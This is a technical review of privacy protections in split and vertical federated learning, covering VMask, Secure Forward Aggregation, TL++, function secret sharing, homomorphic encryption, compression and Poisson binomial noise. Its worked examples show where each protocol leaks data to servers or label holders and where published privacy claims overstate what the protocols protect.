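Secure aggregation cannot prevent this attack, because the client uses only its own data and its own part of the model. Tan and colleagues' defence, VMask, divides the weights of selected client layers into secret shares, so the client never has a complete trained model. The attack then did no better than with randomly chosen client weights, and the main model lost at most 0.34 percentage points of accuracy on average. With DistilBERT, a language model with 67 million weights, training took 1.8 times as long as usual.

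VMask lets the label holder set a "privacy budget". The label holder runs the attack on a copy of the client's model and hides more layers until the measured leak is within that budget. This is not a proven limit, because a better attack could reveal more. Some leakage is also unavoidable, because a client's features may predict the label without any help from training.

### Secure Forward Aggregation

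*Secure Forward Aggregation for Vertical Federated Neural Networks* (Cai, Chai et al., 2022) addresses the two-party problem, in which the label holder can subtract its own term from the sum. In the paper's method, the other party adds a secret "weight mask" to the label holder's weights, so the label holder never learns its full contribution to the sum.

Let a be the label holder's features and p the other party's features. Their visible weights are W_A and W_P, and the secret weights are W_mask.

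1. Before training, the other party chooses W_mask at random, encrypts it with its own key and sends it to the label holder.
2. For each record, the label holder uses homomorphic encryption to multiply the encrypted W_mask by a. The result is an encrypted mask, W_mask × a.
3. The label holder subtracts a random number r from the encrypted mask and sends the result to the other party.
4. The other party decrypts it, adds its own term W_P × p and returns the sum.
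5. The label holder adds r and its visible term W_A × a. It now has the total, (W_A + W_mask) × a + W_P × p.

For example, suppose a is 2, W_A is 1, W_mask is 7 and the other party's term is 3. The mask is 14. With r = 5, the other party decrypts 9 and returns 12. The label holder adds 5 and 2 to get 19. If it subtracts its visible term, it gets 17, not the other party's 3.

The random number r prevents the other party from reading the label holder's data from the mask. Training updates the visible weights in the usual way and never changes W_mask. The secret weights are part of the model, so the method adds no noise to the total, and the visible weights can adjust to them.

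Cai and colleagues compared the method with a centralised network trained on all the data and with an ordinary split network that concatenates the partial outputs. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Centralised | Ordinary split | Secure Forward Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector (105 classes) | 91.28% | 86.43% | 90.86% |
| News20 (20 classes) | 83.63% | 79.76% | 83.86% |
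| Amazon (2 classes) | 77.46% | 72.86% | 77.44% |

The improvement over the ordinary split comes from cutting the network earlier, not from the masks. All the networks had six layers, but the clients held five in the ordinary split and only one with Secure Forward Aggregation. An earlier cut lets the network combine the parties' features sooner, which raises accuracy but normally makes reconstruction easier. At equal depth, the method was only about as accurate as an ordinary split with one client layer fewer. The case for Secure Forward Aggregation therefore depends on whether the masks make an early cut safe.

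### Does the weight mask hide the other party's data?

Cai and colleagues argue that the label holder cannot work out the other party's term, because infinitely many masks are consistent with what it sees. This is true for one record on its own, but the masks for different records are not independent, because they all come from the same W_mask and from features that the label holder knows. The following argument is derived from the published algorithm, not taken from a published attack.

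Suppose W_mask is 7 and a batch contains four customers. The last column shows what the label holder has after subtracting its visible term.

| Customer | Label holder's feature | Mask | Other party's term | What the label holder can compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| 3 | 4 | 28 | 1 | 29 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Customers 1 and 2 have the same feature value, so they have the same mask. The label holder subtracts 17 from 19 and learns that the other party's terms for these customers differ by 2. Customer 4's feature is zero, so there is no mask and the label holder can read the other party's term, 6, directly.

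The masks also cancel when one customer's feature is a multiple of another's. Customer 3's feature is twice customer 1's, so the label holder can compute 29 − 2 × 17 = −5. This equals 1 − 2 × 3, the other party's term for customer 3 minus twice its term for customer 1. If the label holder learned the term for customer 1 in some other way, it could also work out that W_mask is 7 and remove every mask.

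In general, such combinations exist whenever a batch has more records than the label holder has features. Cai and colleagues divided the Amazon data's 257 features equally between the parties and used batches of 256 records, so each batch gives the label holder about 128 independent combinations that contain no mask. The Sector data has 55,197 features, so a batch of 256 would usually give none unless some records have identical or empty features. After training, the weights stop changing, so the label holder can combine records from different batches, which makes the leak larger.

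Repeated passes create another leak, regardless of the number of features. If the label holder has only one layer before the cut, as in Cai and colleagues' main tests, a record has the same mask in every pass. The label holder can then cancel the mask by subtracting one pass from the next, leaving the change in the other party's term, which is enough for the attack on repeated totals. If that party has a single feature, the attack could recover it, except for its sign, even with the weight mask in place. Reusing the mask violates ordinary secure aggregation's requirement for fresh masks.

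Cai and colleagues tested their method against a reconstruction attack on clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. With one client layer and no masks, the attack reached a mean squared error of 0.055. With the masks, it failed, and its error grew as it trained. But the attack treated the masked values as the other party's real outputs, so it searched for images that would produce the wrong numbers. It also did not compare records or passes, so its failure is little evidence that the method would stop an attack that does.

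The weight mask still has some value because it usually prevents the label holder from reading the other party's term for a single record. Knowing the difference between two terms also doesn't, by itself, reconstruct a record. But the claim that the method protects raw data "perfectly" is wrong.

The flaw is hard to repair because W_mask is part of the model. Choosing a new one for every batch would change the predictions unless the label holder could correct for the change, in which case it could also remove the mask. Two parties therefore need a different approach, such as adding noise or hiding the total from the label holder. Jin and colleagues' three-machine protocol hides both the total and its terms by running the server's layers on secret shares, but this is slower than computing on ordinary numbers.

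## What can be protected when each client holds its own records?

In a horizontal split, secure aggregation can hide each client's model inside an average, but it cannot hide the partial outputs, because the server needs each record's output separately. Hiding those outputs requires either secret sharing between two servers that do not collude or encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted data. Both limit the layers a server can run, and most versions make training far slower.

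### Averaging the client models

In split federated learning, all clients train in parallel, each with its own copy of the client part of the model, and a server occasionally averages the copies. Secure aggregation suits this averaging step well. Suppose that after some training the first weight is 1.008 at one hospital and 1.002 at the other. With pairwise masks, the server can recover only the total, 2.010, and returns the average, 1.005. Because averaging is infrequent, the protocols built for thousands of phones fit this setting.

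Between rounds of averaging, each hospital still sends its partial outputs in readable form. Batbaatar and Yoon (2026) note in *TL++* that this is a general limit of secure aggregation, which protects model updates but leaves the intermediate values of split learning exposed.

Averaging can also make the partial outputs easier to interpret. Every client starts the next round from the average, so a server that knows the average has each client's exact weights for the first batch and a close approximation afterwards. As in the toy network, the server may be able to use those weights to recover the records from the partial outputs, and it could then recompute the weight update that the masks were supposed to hide.

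Having different organisations handle the training and the averaging reduces this risk. *Guarding the Middle* (Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan, 2026) describes a U-shaped system in which a training server runs the middle layers and a parameter server does the averaging. If the two do not collude, the training server need not learn the clients' weights. This matters for the paper's own attack, because its formula trains the decoder on outputs from the client's actual layers, even though the threat model gives the curious server only the structure of those layers and some similar images. Against an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the reconstructions scored 0.949 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

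### Altering the partial outputs, or not sending them

Zaland and colleagues propose KD-UFSL, a defence that tries to restore averaging. Clients add noise to their images, and a server puts the clients into groups of at least k members (k = 3 in the main tests). The server then averages the partial outputs within each group before running the middle layers. The researchers argue that this makes each client's output indistinguishable from the others in its group.

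Averaging the clients' partial outputs, as the method is described, would make predictions much less accurate. Suppose three clients send photographs from ten equally common classes. Even if a network could recover all three labels from the average, it could not match them to the clients. It could do no better than predict the most common of the three labels for every client, which would be right about 43% of the time. Yet the paper reports a loss of only 2% to 2.5% in accuracy. The detailed algorithm leaves out the averaging and passes each client's own output to a server network that the group shares, so the experiments probably followed that version. In both versions, a server receives the individual outputs before any grouping takes effect.

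The measured protection varied across networks and datasets. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the defence lowered the similarity score from 0.949 to 0.547. But in four of the twelve combinations of network and dataset, the attack's mean squared error was lower with the defence than without it. Moving the cut deeper had a larger effect. With one more block at the client, the similarity score on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.035.

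*Hybrid Federated and Split Learning for Privacy Preserving Clinical Prediction* (2026) also limits the size of the partial outputs and adds noise to them. It tests the resulting privacy with membership inference instead of assuming that distributed training is private.

*SplitML* (Trivedi, Boudguiga and colleagues, 2026) removes partial outputs from training. Each client trains a complete network on its own machine. The clients encrypt the weights of the first few layers and send them to a server for averaging, while the later layers stay private and can differ between clients. This closes both gaps during training, but each client must be able to train a whole network, which split learning was meant to avoid. The companies in the paper's example, which analyse security logs, may well have enough computing power.

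SplitML averages the weights with homomorphic encryption, under a key that the clients hold jointly:

1. Each client encrypts its shared weights with the joint public key.
2. The server adds the encrypted weights and divides by the number of clients.
3. Each client partly decrypts the result with its own piece of the secret key.
4. The server combines these partial decryptions into the readable average and returns it.

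The server therefore learns the average, just as it does with secure aggregation. The paper says elsewhere that the weights stay encrypted throughout and that the server cannot inspect them, which contradicts its own algorithm. As usual, the server can also work out one client's weights if all the other clients collude with it.

Trivedi and colleagues say that differential privacy offers some protection against such collusion, but they add no noise for that purpose and rely instead on the encryption scheme's rounding errors and on noise meant to protect its secret key. They also cite a study in which the rounding errors depended on the encrypted data. Accounting for this raised the privacy loss over 50 iterations from below 0.5 to about 2. SplitML's claim of differential privacy therefore needs a separate proof for the clients' weights.

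A client uses partial outputs again when it wants a second opinion on a prediction. It encrypts the partial output with its own key and sends it to other clients. They run their private later layers on the encrypted numbers and return encrypted labels or scores, which the first client decrypts and puts to a vote. This works because all the clients have the same first layers. The server is not involved, and the other clients never see the unencrypted partial output.

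### Dividing a partial output between two servers

TL++ keeps the ordinary split but hides the partial outputs with secret sharing. An orchestrator manages the training, and an independent helper holds the second share of every partial output. The orchestrator draws each batch from all the clients' records, so training matches training on pooled data. TL++ also has an open mode, which has no helper and lets the orchestrator see everything.

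The toy network can illustrate one step of the secure mode, if its server part only computes a weighted sum.

1. The client's partial output is (3, 0.5). It draws random numbers, here (5, −2), and sends them to the orchestrator. It sends the difference, (−2, 2.5), to the helper.
2. Each server applies the weights 0.2 and 0.4 to its share. The orchestrator gets 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × (−2) = 0.2, and the helper gets 0.2 × (−2) + 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.6.
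3. The helper sends 0.6 to the orchestrator, which adds the two results. The prediction is 0.8, as in ordinary split learning.
4. The orchestrator compares the prediction with the label, 1, and sends the helper the gradient at the output, −0.2.
5. Each server computes what the paper calls its share of the gradient at the cut layer and returns it to the client, which adds the two.

Step 2 works because applying the layer's weights to each share and adding the results gives the same answer as applying them to the total. If the layer also has a constant term, only one server adds it. ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, cannot be applied to each share separately in this way. For example, shares of 1 and −2 add up to −1, which ReLU turns into 0. If each server applies ReLU to its own share, the results are 1 and 0, which add up to 1.

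The exact version of TL++ can therefore give the servers only linear layers. In the image network that Batbaatar and Yoon tested, the servers can get only the last layer, which has about 5,000 of the 3.2 million weights, and the clients have to train the rest.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. Cut 1 comes after the first of three convolutional blocks, and cut 3 comes just before the last layer. Training on pooled data reached 92.03%. The traffic and network times are calculations for ten clients and a batch of 128, not measurements.

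| Mode | Cut | Accuracy | Traffic per step | Network time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | 91.41% | 20.9 MB | 168 ms |
| Open | 3 | 89.67% | 273 MB | Not stated |
| Secure, approximate | 1 | 90.36% | 64.2 MB | 304 ms |
| Secure, exact | 3 | 90.93% | 560 MB | 2,977 ms |

The paper's main comparison, 91.41% against 90.93%, involves two different cuts, so the difference of about half a point does not measure the effect of secret sharing. The change of cut also explains most of the extra traffic. Secret sharing roughly doubles the traffic at the cut layer, but at cut 3 this only raises it from about 0.26 MB to 0.52 MB for 128 partial outputs of 512 numbers. Nearly all of the 560 MB comes from synchronizing the clients' large models after every batch. Averaging the models less often would reduce this traffic, but training would then no longer exactly match training on pooled data.

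The approximate mode's results cast doubt on how well the shares hide the partial outputs. At cut 1, the servers apply ReLU separately to each share, yet accuracy still reached 90.36%. If the random numbers had been much larger than the partial outputs, they should have drowned out the signal at the first ReLU. The random numbers were therefore probably small, which would make the helper's share a noisy copy of the partial output. Batbaatar and Yoon state their guarantee for an ideal scheme in which numbers wrap around within a finite range, as in secure aggregation, so it applies only to implementations that meet that condition.

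### Does TL++ hide the gradient?

Batbaatar and Yoon's equations show that at least one server sees the gradient at the cut layer, although they write that neither does. This argument is a new derivation from those equations and does not come from the paper or a published attack.

When the server part is linear, the gradient at the cut layer is the gradient at the output multiplied by the server's weights. In the example, that is −0.2 × (0.2, 0.4) = (−0.04, −0.08). Both servers have the weights, which they need for the forward pass, and the output gradient, which the orchestrator computes and sends to the helper. Each server can therefore compute the complete cut-layer gradient for every record.

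The equations also count this gradient twice. Let H be the output gradient, and let Aₖ and Yₖ be server k's share of the partial output and its result. The paper defines server k's share of the gradient as

Gₖ = H × ∂Yₖ/∂Aₖ,

and has the client compute G = G₁ + G₂. But ∂Yₖ/∂Aₖ is just the matrix of weights W, which is the same for both servers. So G₁ and G₂ are both equal to HW, the full gradient, and their sum is 2HW. In the example, the client would get (−0.08, −0.16), twice the correct value.

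The client can easily fix the error by using one server's message or halving the sum. With plain gradient descent, leaving the error in doubles the clients' effective learning rate, so training would still work. But the update would no longer be identical to the open mode's, as the paper claims to prove it is.

At cut 3 the two modes should perform equally well, apart from chance, but the results suggest that they differed in some way. Batbaatar and Yoon tested nine versions of the task, with two to ten classes. The secure mode was more accurate in eight of them, and its average lead over all nine was one point. A doubled gradient could explain this, but so could other differences between the runs, and the software may add the gradients correctly.

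### What the two servers still learn

The orchestrator receives the labels openly. The protocol does not send them to the helper, but the helper can read them from the output gradient. As in logistic regression, that gradient is usually the predicted probabilities minus the label. Its one negative entry therefore marks the correct class, and the other entries are the predicted probabilities of the other classes. Batbaatar and Yoon acknowledge that this gradient depends on the labels, and they exclude labels and outputs from their guarantee.

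The orchestrator also sees the network's outputs. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, these are ten numbers, each a known weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the partial output. Ten equations cannot determine 512 unknowns, so most of the partial output stays hidden. But the ten numbers still reveal something about the record, and the orchestrator knows the clients' weights because it distributes them after each step. In the toy network, it could compute the first measurement from the prediction alone.

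The clients' weight gradients could reveal more. In the toy network, the gradient for the first unit's weights is −0.04 × (2, 1) = (−0.08, −0.04). An orchestrator that knows the factor −0.04 can divide the gradient by it to recover the whole record, (2, 1). If a client has several records in the batch, its gradient is the sum of theirs, which makes the attack harder.

The paper is inconsistent about whether TL++ protects these gradients. It says the orchestrator combines them in secure mode the same way as in open mode, where clients send them unprotected, but its overhead estimates include secret shares of the gradients. Only the version with secret shares hides each client's gradient inside a total, so a secure system would need secure aggregation for the client models as well as secret sharing for the partial outputs.

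### Function secret sharing

*Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025) also uses two servers that do not collude, but it can handle ReLU and keeps the outputs and labels with the client. It uses function secret sharing, in which both servers receive the same masked number and each holds a share of the function to apply to it.

Suppose a number in the partial output is −1 and the mask is 6. Both servers receive 5. They must evaluate the function "subtract 6, then apply ReLU", which gives 0. Each server uses its key to compute one share of the answer, for example 9 and −9. The shares add up to 0, and neither key alone reveals the 6.

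For weighted sums, the servers have to multiply hidden inputs by hidden weights, because this method keeps the model secret too. They do this with Beaver triples, which are shares of two random numbers u and v and of their product. To multiply x by y, the servers reveal only x − u and y − v to each other, which look random, and use the identity

xy = (x − u)(y − v) + (x − u)v + u(y − v) + uv.

The servers already hold shares of uv. Every other term on the right is either a product of known numbers or a known number times a shared one, so each server can compute its share of xy.

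The split is U-shaped, so the servers return shares of their result and the client adds them, runs the last layer and computes the loss. This prevents the output and label leaks that occur in TL++. The table compares the method with an unprotected U-shaped split on a small four-layer network trained for ten passes over the data.

| Dataset | Accuracy, unprotected | Accuracy, protected | Training time, unprotected | Training time, protected |
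|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.30% | 97.21% | 1.44 minutes | 171 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.65% | 79.23% | 1.53 minutes | 362 minutes |
| CIFAR | 65.79% | 45.78% | 1.20 minutes | 570 minutes |

The accuracy lost on CIFAR seems to come from how the split version was built or trained, so it may be possible to fix. Khan and colleagues attribute the loss to the difficulty of the dataset, but in their own comparison, AriaNN, an earlier system that applies function secret sharing to the entire network, reached 65.57% on the same data, almost as high as unprotected training. AriaNN took 2,234 minutes, about four times as long as the split version, so splitting the network saves a lot of time.

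The paper's security proofs are informal and address particular attacks, on the grounds that a server cannot train a useful attack model on masked values. The underlying cryptography supports the stronger claim that a single server's messages reveal nothing about the hidden values, but the paper does not prove this for the whole training protocol. The proof also uses the same symbol, α, for the masks on the partial output and the gradient, which must be separate random numbers. If they were equal, a server could subtract one message from the other and learn the difference between the partial output and the gradient.

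Secret sharing can also be used in the clients' layers. *FedVS* (Li, Yao and Liu, 2023) does this for vertical splits. The clients secret-share their data and models, compute on the shares, and let the server reconstruct only the sum of the partial outputs. The guarantee holds against a curious server and colluding clients, even if they have unlimited computing power. Training can continue when some clients are slow, although Amalanshu, Sirvi and Inouye (2024) point out in *Decoupled Vertical Federated Learning for Practical Training on Vertically Partitioned Data* that the number of failures must stay within a limit. Computing on shares allows addition and multiplication but not comparisons, so the client layers must be polynomials and cannot use ReLU. FedVS does not help two hospitals with different patients, because its result is still one sum over all the clients.

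### Encrypting the server's layers

Homomorphic encryption removes the need for a second server. *CURE* (Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a single client that wants to store its data on a server and have the server do part of the training. It reverses the usual order, so the server runs the first layers, and the client runs the last ones and keeps the labels.

1. The server holds its weights in encrypted form, under the client's key. It runs its layers on the data and sends the encrypted result to the client.
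2. The client decrypts the result, finishes the prediction and computes the loss.
3. The client encrypts the gradient for the server's layers and sends it back.
4. The server updates its encrypted weights without decrypting anything.

If the client encrypts the data as well as the labels, the server sees no readable values. Leaving the data unencrypted saves computation, but CURE then protects only the labels. Kanpak and colleagues prove by simulation, as in the proof for secure aggregation, that anyone could imitate an honest-but-curious server's view by encrypting meaningless numbers. The proof covers the outputs, labels and gradients that TL++ exposes.

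The encryption scheme supports only addition and multiplication, so the server's layers use a polynomial of degree 3 in place of ReLU. Accuracy fell slightly, from 97.25% to 97.19% for a digit classifier and by at most 0.88 points across four networks. Kanpak and colleagues obtained these figures by adding realistic amounts of encryption noise to ordinary training, because training to convergence under full encryption would take too long. They checked the noise against three encrypted passes over the data.

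On a dataset of heart recordings, one pass with a single encrypted layer took 5.28 hours on 6 processor cores and 0.73 hours on 40. An earlier encrypted split learning system needed 20.15 hours on 6 cores. For images of digits, the paper reports 3.17 hours per pass on 40 cores, but also 1.476 seconds per image for the same network and split. At that speed, the standard training set of 60,000 images would take almost 25 hours, unless the test used fewer images or processed several at once.

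Handing work to the server does not always save the client time. Training an image network called LeNet entirely locally took the client 23.0 seconds. When the server ran the first two layers, the client's time rose to 37.1 seconds, because encrypting and decrypting the large intermediate results took longer than running those layers locally. When the server ran three layers, the client's time fell to 15.4 seconds.

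| Method | Trust required | Layers the server can run | Readable by a server | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL++, exact mode | Two servers do not collude | Weighted sums | Outputs, labels, cut-layer gradients | 560 MB per step, against 273 MB in the open mode at the same cut |
| Split Happens | Two servers do not collude | Weighted sums and ReLU | No outputs or labels | About 120 to 1,040 times the unprotected training time |
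| CURE | Only the encryption | Weighted sums, convolutions, average pooling, polynomials | Nothing, if the client encrypts the data | 0.73 hours per pass on heart recordings, with one encrypted layer and 40 cores |

These figures come from different networks and machines, so they do not rank the methods precisely. TL++ needs the least computation, but it gives the servers the least work and reveals the most information to them. Function secret sharing is a better match for hospitals that can find two independent operators and accept small networks and long training times. CURE has the strongest proof, but it does not yet let several hospitals train together, because all its encrypted weights depend on one client's key. Extending it to several clients would require a joint key like SplitML's, and Kanpak and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

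## Can compression and noise be combined with secure aggregation?

Compression can be combined with secure aggregation if the sum of the clients' compressed messages is still meaningful, and noise can be added if it takes the form of integers in a limited range. Compression reduces traffic and may hinder reconstruction, but only noise can put a proven limit on what the sum reveals. In PBM-VFL, Tran and colleagues' method for combining noise with secure aggregation, that limit is far weaker than it first appears, and most of the reported reduction in traffic seems to come from a mistake in units.

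### Which compression survives addition

A projection multiplies the partial output by a fixed matrix R to get a shorter list. Because it is linear, adding the projected outputs gives the same result as projecting their sum: Rz₁ + Rz₂ = R(z₁ + z₂). In the toy network, the bank's partial output is (2, 1) and the hospital's is (1, −0.5). Suppose each client sends a single number, 0.6 times its first value plus 0.8 times its second. The bank sends 2 and the hospital sends 0.2. The server gets the sum, 2.2, which equals the projection of the true total, (3, 0.5).

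The clients could even use different matrices if the server trained on the compressed sum, because each projection would be one more layer of that client's model. The simplest compression in a vertical split is therefore to give each client's part of the model a narrow last layer.

Quantization works with secure aggregation if all clients use the same scale. Suppose the bank counts in steps of 0.5 and the hospital in steps of 0.25. Their first values, 2 and 1, both become 4. The server receives only the total, 8, and cannot convert it back because it does not know how many of the 8 steps came from each client. With a common step of 0.5, the values become 4 and 2, and the total of 6 converts back to 3. The clients have to agree on the range in advance, so a client with small values gets coarser rounding than it would choose.

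Top-k selection, in which each client sends only its k largest values and their positions, does not work with secure aggregation. Suppose the bank has (5, 0, 1, 0), the hospital has (0, 1, 0, 4), and each sends one value. The bank sends 5 for the first position and the hospital sends 4 for the fourth. The masks cancel only if the server adds the two messages, but the result, 9, belongs to neither position. The clients could fill the gaps with zeros and mask the whole list, but then their messages would be as long as without top-k. *LightSplit* points out that the positions also reveal to the server which units respond most strongly to each input.

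Using a common set of positions, which the clients could draw from a shared random seed, solves both problems. But the compression is then a linear projection that no longer selects the largest values of each record.

Compression has to come before masking. A masked number is equally likely to take any value, so no lossless code can shorten it on average. Rounding it would stop the masks from cancelling.

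### How many bits a masked value needs

If M clients each send an integer from 0 to L, the modulus must exceed the largest possible total, ML, so each masked value takes log₂(ML + 1) bits, rounded up. This is about log₂M bits more than an unmasked value.

| Bits per value before masking | With 4 clients | With 10 clients | With 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
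| 8 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| 16 | 18 | 20 | 26 |

The extra bits from masking matter most when the rounding is coarse. With four clients, masking adds two bits to each value, which triples the size of a one-bit value but increases a 16-bit value by only an eighth.

If the server returns the gradient at 32 bits, quantizing the partial outputs saves less than half the traffic. With four clients and 8-bit values, each number takes a client 10 bits to send and 32 to receive, instead of 32 each way, a saving of 34%. The gradient needs no masks, so the server may also compress it in any way the clients can reverse. A projection shortens both messages, because the gradient has as many numbers as the list the client sent.

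### What projection achieves on its own

*LightSplit* applies a random projection to split learning without secure aggregation. The server draws the projection matrix before training and sends it to all the clients, so it knows how they compress their outputs. In one image network, the client reduces a partial output of 4,096 numbers to 512, 256 or 128. The server uses the same matrix to expand the compressed output to its original length, then runs its layers on the result. With five clients and 100 passes over CIFAR-10, 32-fold compression cuts the traffic from 152.6 to 4.8 gigabytes.

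The expanded list is only an approximation. In the toy example, expanding 2.2 gives (1.32, 1.76), from which the server predicts 0.97 instead of 0.8. Training can adapt to such errors because a random projection roughly preserves the relative distances between partial outputs, so records of different classes usually stay apart.

The table shows the mean squared error of SDAR, the attack by Zhu and colleagues, on CIFAR-10. Higher values mean better protection. The figures leave out an optional penalty that pulls the partial outputs of each class together.

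| Compression | 4 client blocks, labels hidden | 7 client blocks, labels hidden | 7 client blocks, server has labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0076 | 0.0232 | 0.0219 |
| 8-fold | 0.0163 | 0.0303 | 0.0322 |
| 16-fold | 0.0182 | 0.0499 | 0.0294 |
| 32-fold | 0.0243 | 0.0998 | 0.0377 |

The protection was strong only with a deep cut, heavy compression and hidden labels. With four client blocks, 32-fold compression raised the error about as much as moving the cut to seven blocks without compression. The last column is the most relevant to vertical splits, where the server usually has the labels. In that column, 32-fold compression less than doubled the error.

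Tests of two other attacks were less informative. Against FORA, which trains a substitute for the client's layers on public data, 8-fold compression raised the perceptual distance between originals and reconstructions from 0.467 to 0.628, but further compression made almost no difference. UnSplit produced entirely black reconstructions, and with the shallower cut their error was nearly the same at every compression ratio. The attack was evidently not working, so its error does not show how well a working attack would do.

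*LightSplit* argues that trained compressors leak more than random projections because they preserve the structure that attacks exploit. But in one test, with seven client blocks, hidden labels and 8-fold compression, SDAR's reconstruction error was higher with a small trained compressor (0.0489) than with the projection (0.0303), and the trained compressor also leaked less by the other image-quality measures.

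Compression by a factor of 32 reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 82.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.5% to 51.3% on CIFAR-100. Replacing the fixed expansion with a trained network on the server raised accuracy to 82.7% and 52.5%, respectively. According to the abstract, the method keeps more than 95% of the original accuracy at this ratio, but in the main comparison it did so only on images of clothing.

The paper claims no formal guarantee, with good reason. A projection discards information, but it does not limit how much can be inferred from the numbers that remain. If realistic images occupy a small part of all possible images, a short list of numbers may be enough to identify one of them. *LightSplit* cites a proof that such a signal can be recovered from far fewer measurements than the signal has values. It also cites work showing that random projections give formal privacy only if noise is added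 and the data is released once, whereas in training the server sees every record many times.

Repeated passes also weaken the protection that a projection could add to a sum. In the earlier bank-marketing example, a server that knew the weights and colluded with the label holder had 64 equations for 23 unknown inputs. Projecting the 64 numbers down to eight would leave too few equations in one pass. But the weights change during training, so three passes could supply 24 equations.

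### Noise that fits the masks

Differential privacy puts a number on how much a release can reveal. A method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ by one permitted change and any set S of possible results,

P(result in S with the first dataset) ≤ exp(ε) × P(result in S with the second) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Apart from the small allowance δ, the change can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1, and at most about 22,000 times as likely if ε is 10.

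The usual method adds normally distributed noise, but masks need integers in a limited range. Rounding the noise produces integers, but Chen, Özgür and Kairouz (2022), in *The Poisson binomial mechanism for secure and private federated learning*, explain that rounded noise has no upper limit, so the total can wrap around and bias the result. Stronger privacy also needs larger noise and therefore more bits. Their mechanism uses coin tosses instead of added noise.

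Tran and colleagues adapted it to vertical splits. Each client processes every number in its partial output as follows.

1. It limits the number x to the range from −C to C. In the experiments, a tanh function does this, with C = 1.
2. It turns x into a probability, p = ½ + βx/C, where β is at most ¼.
3. It tosses a coin b times with probability p of heads and counts the heads. The count is an integer from 0 to b.
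4. It masks the count, and the server learns only the total number of heads, Q, for all M clients.
5. The server estimates the sum of the original numbers as C/(βb) × (Q − bM/2).

For example, let the bank's number be 0.6 and the hospital's −0.2, with C = 1, β = 0.25 and b = 16. Their probabilities of heads are 0.65 and 0.45. Suppose the bank gets 11 heads and the hospital 6. The server learns the total, 17. It subtracts 16, the number expected if both values were zero, and multiplies the difference by 0.25. Its estimate is 0.25, while the true sum is 0.4.

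The estimate is right on average. Its variance is at most

C²M/(4β²b).

This follows because b tosses have a variance of at most b/4, the M clients' variances add, and the server multiplies the total by C/(βb). In the example, the variance is at most 0.5, so a typical error is about 0.7.

In one CIFAR-10 test, with four clients, β = 0.1 and b = 16, the typical error in the sum was about 2.5, although the true sum could only lie between −4 and 4. According to Tran and colleagues, accuracy with b = 16 was still almost the same as without noise, presumably because the errors average out over many records and passes. But they prove that the noise adds a term to the training error that more training steps do not remove. On activity data from phones, accuracy tended to fall when they used more clients.

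Both the noise and the privacy depend on b and β only through the product bβ². Chen and colleagues therefore recommend making β as large and b as small as possible, which saves bits. For four clients, b = 16 with β = 0.1 and b = 4 with β = 0.2 give about the same privacy, but the first needs 7 bits per masked value and the second 5. Stricter privacy allows a smaller b, so it can reduce traffic.

### How much privacy the noise provides

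Tran and colleagues give the privacy loss in terms of an unspecified constant and report no values of ε for their experiments. The estimates below are new calculations from their formulas and settings.

Changing one client's number from −C to C shifts the expected number of heads by 2βb, while the variance of the total is about Mb/4. Treating the total as normally distributed gives a Rényi privacy loss, a measure that adds up simply over repeated releases, of

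α × (2βb)² / (2 × Mb/4) = 8αbβ²/M,

where α is a parameter of the measure. The loss also adds up over the numbers in the partial output and over training passes. If the total is ρα, it converts to ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)). The table applies this to four clients with 16 numbers each, for the number of passes that training needed to reach 80% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. It covers one client's part of one record, with δ = 0.00001.

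| Tosses b | β | Passes | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 411 | 682 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 54 | 240 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 64 | 251 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 41 | 308 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 30 | 472 |

An ε of 240 guarantees practically no privacy. Adding more noise did not always help, because training then took longer. With b = 4, lowering β from 0.15 to 0.10 more than halved the privacy loss per pass, but the number of passes rose almost eightfold. The theorem therefore does not rule out a successful attack, though these figures do not show that one would succeed. The paper leaves testing attacks to future work.

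Privacy for a whole record is weaker still, because changing the record can shift every client's number. With four clients, the shift can be four times as large, which makes the Rényi loss 16 times as large.

Federated learning does better because one noisy sum covers a batch of B records instead of a single record. Tran and colleagues' bound on the loss per record in split learning is at least B times as high as in comparable federated learning, or 100 times as high with their CIFAR-10 batch size.

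A vertical split also loses a standard source of extra privacy. Keeping secret which records are in a batch hides each record to some extent, but here the clients and the server must all know which records are in the batch so that they process the same ones together.

The guarantee also applies to the gradient the server returns, because the server computes it from the noisy total. But the guarantee covers only the clients' features. The server uses the labels without noise, so the gradient can still reveal them.

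### Does the guarantee cover a client's whole dataset?

Tran and colleagues define "feature privacy" as protection for all the data that one client holds, across all records, but their proof does not establish this. They first find the privacy loss for one client's part of one record, then extend it to the full dataset by parallel composition. Under this rule, losses do not add up if each release uses a separate part of the data and the permitted change affects only one part. Here, the permitted change replaces a client's whole dataset, which changes the client's contribution to every record's total, so the losses add up. With N records, the correct bound is N times the published one, or 50,000 times for the CIFAR-10 training set.

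A simple case shows that the published bound cannot be right for whole datasets. Suppose the first number in a hospital's partial output is either always 1 or always −1 across its records, and the server knows the other clients' values. With four clients, β = 0.1 and b = 16, the two possible totals for each record differ by 2 and the typical error is 2.5, so the server can hardly distinguish the two cases using one record. Averaging over 50,000 records reduces the typical error to about 0.01, and the server can then distinguish them with near certainty.

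The published bound holds for one client's part of one record, the unit used in the table above. It therefore limits, though only weakly, what a hospital reveals about one patient, but it does not cover facts that are true of all the hospital's patients.

### The comparison with local noise

Secure aggregation lets each client add less noise, because the noise from all clients protects each one. Without it, the server reads each client's numbers directly, so each client has to add enough noise to protect its own numbers (local noise). For the same privacy, the total has M times as much variance with local noise as with the Poisson binomial mechanism.

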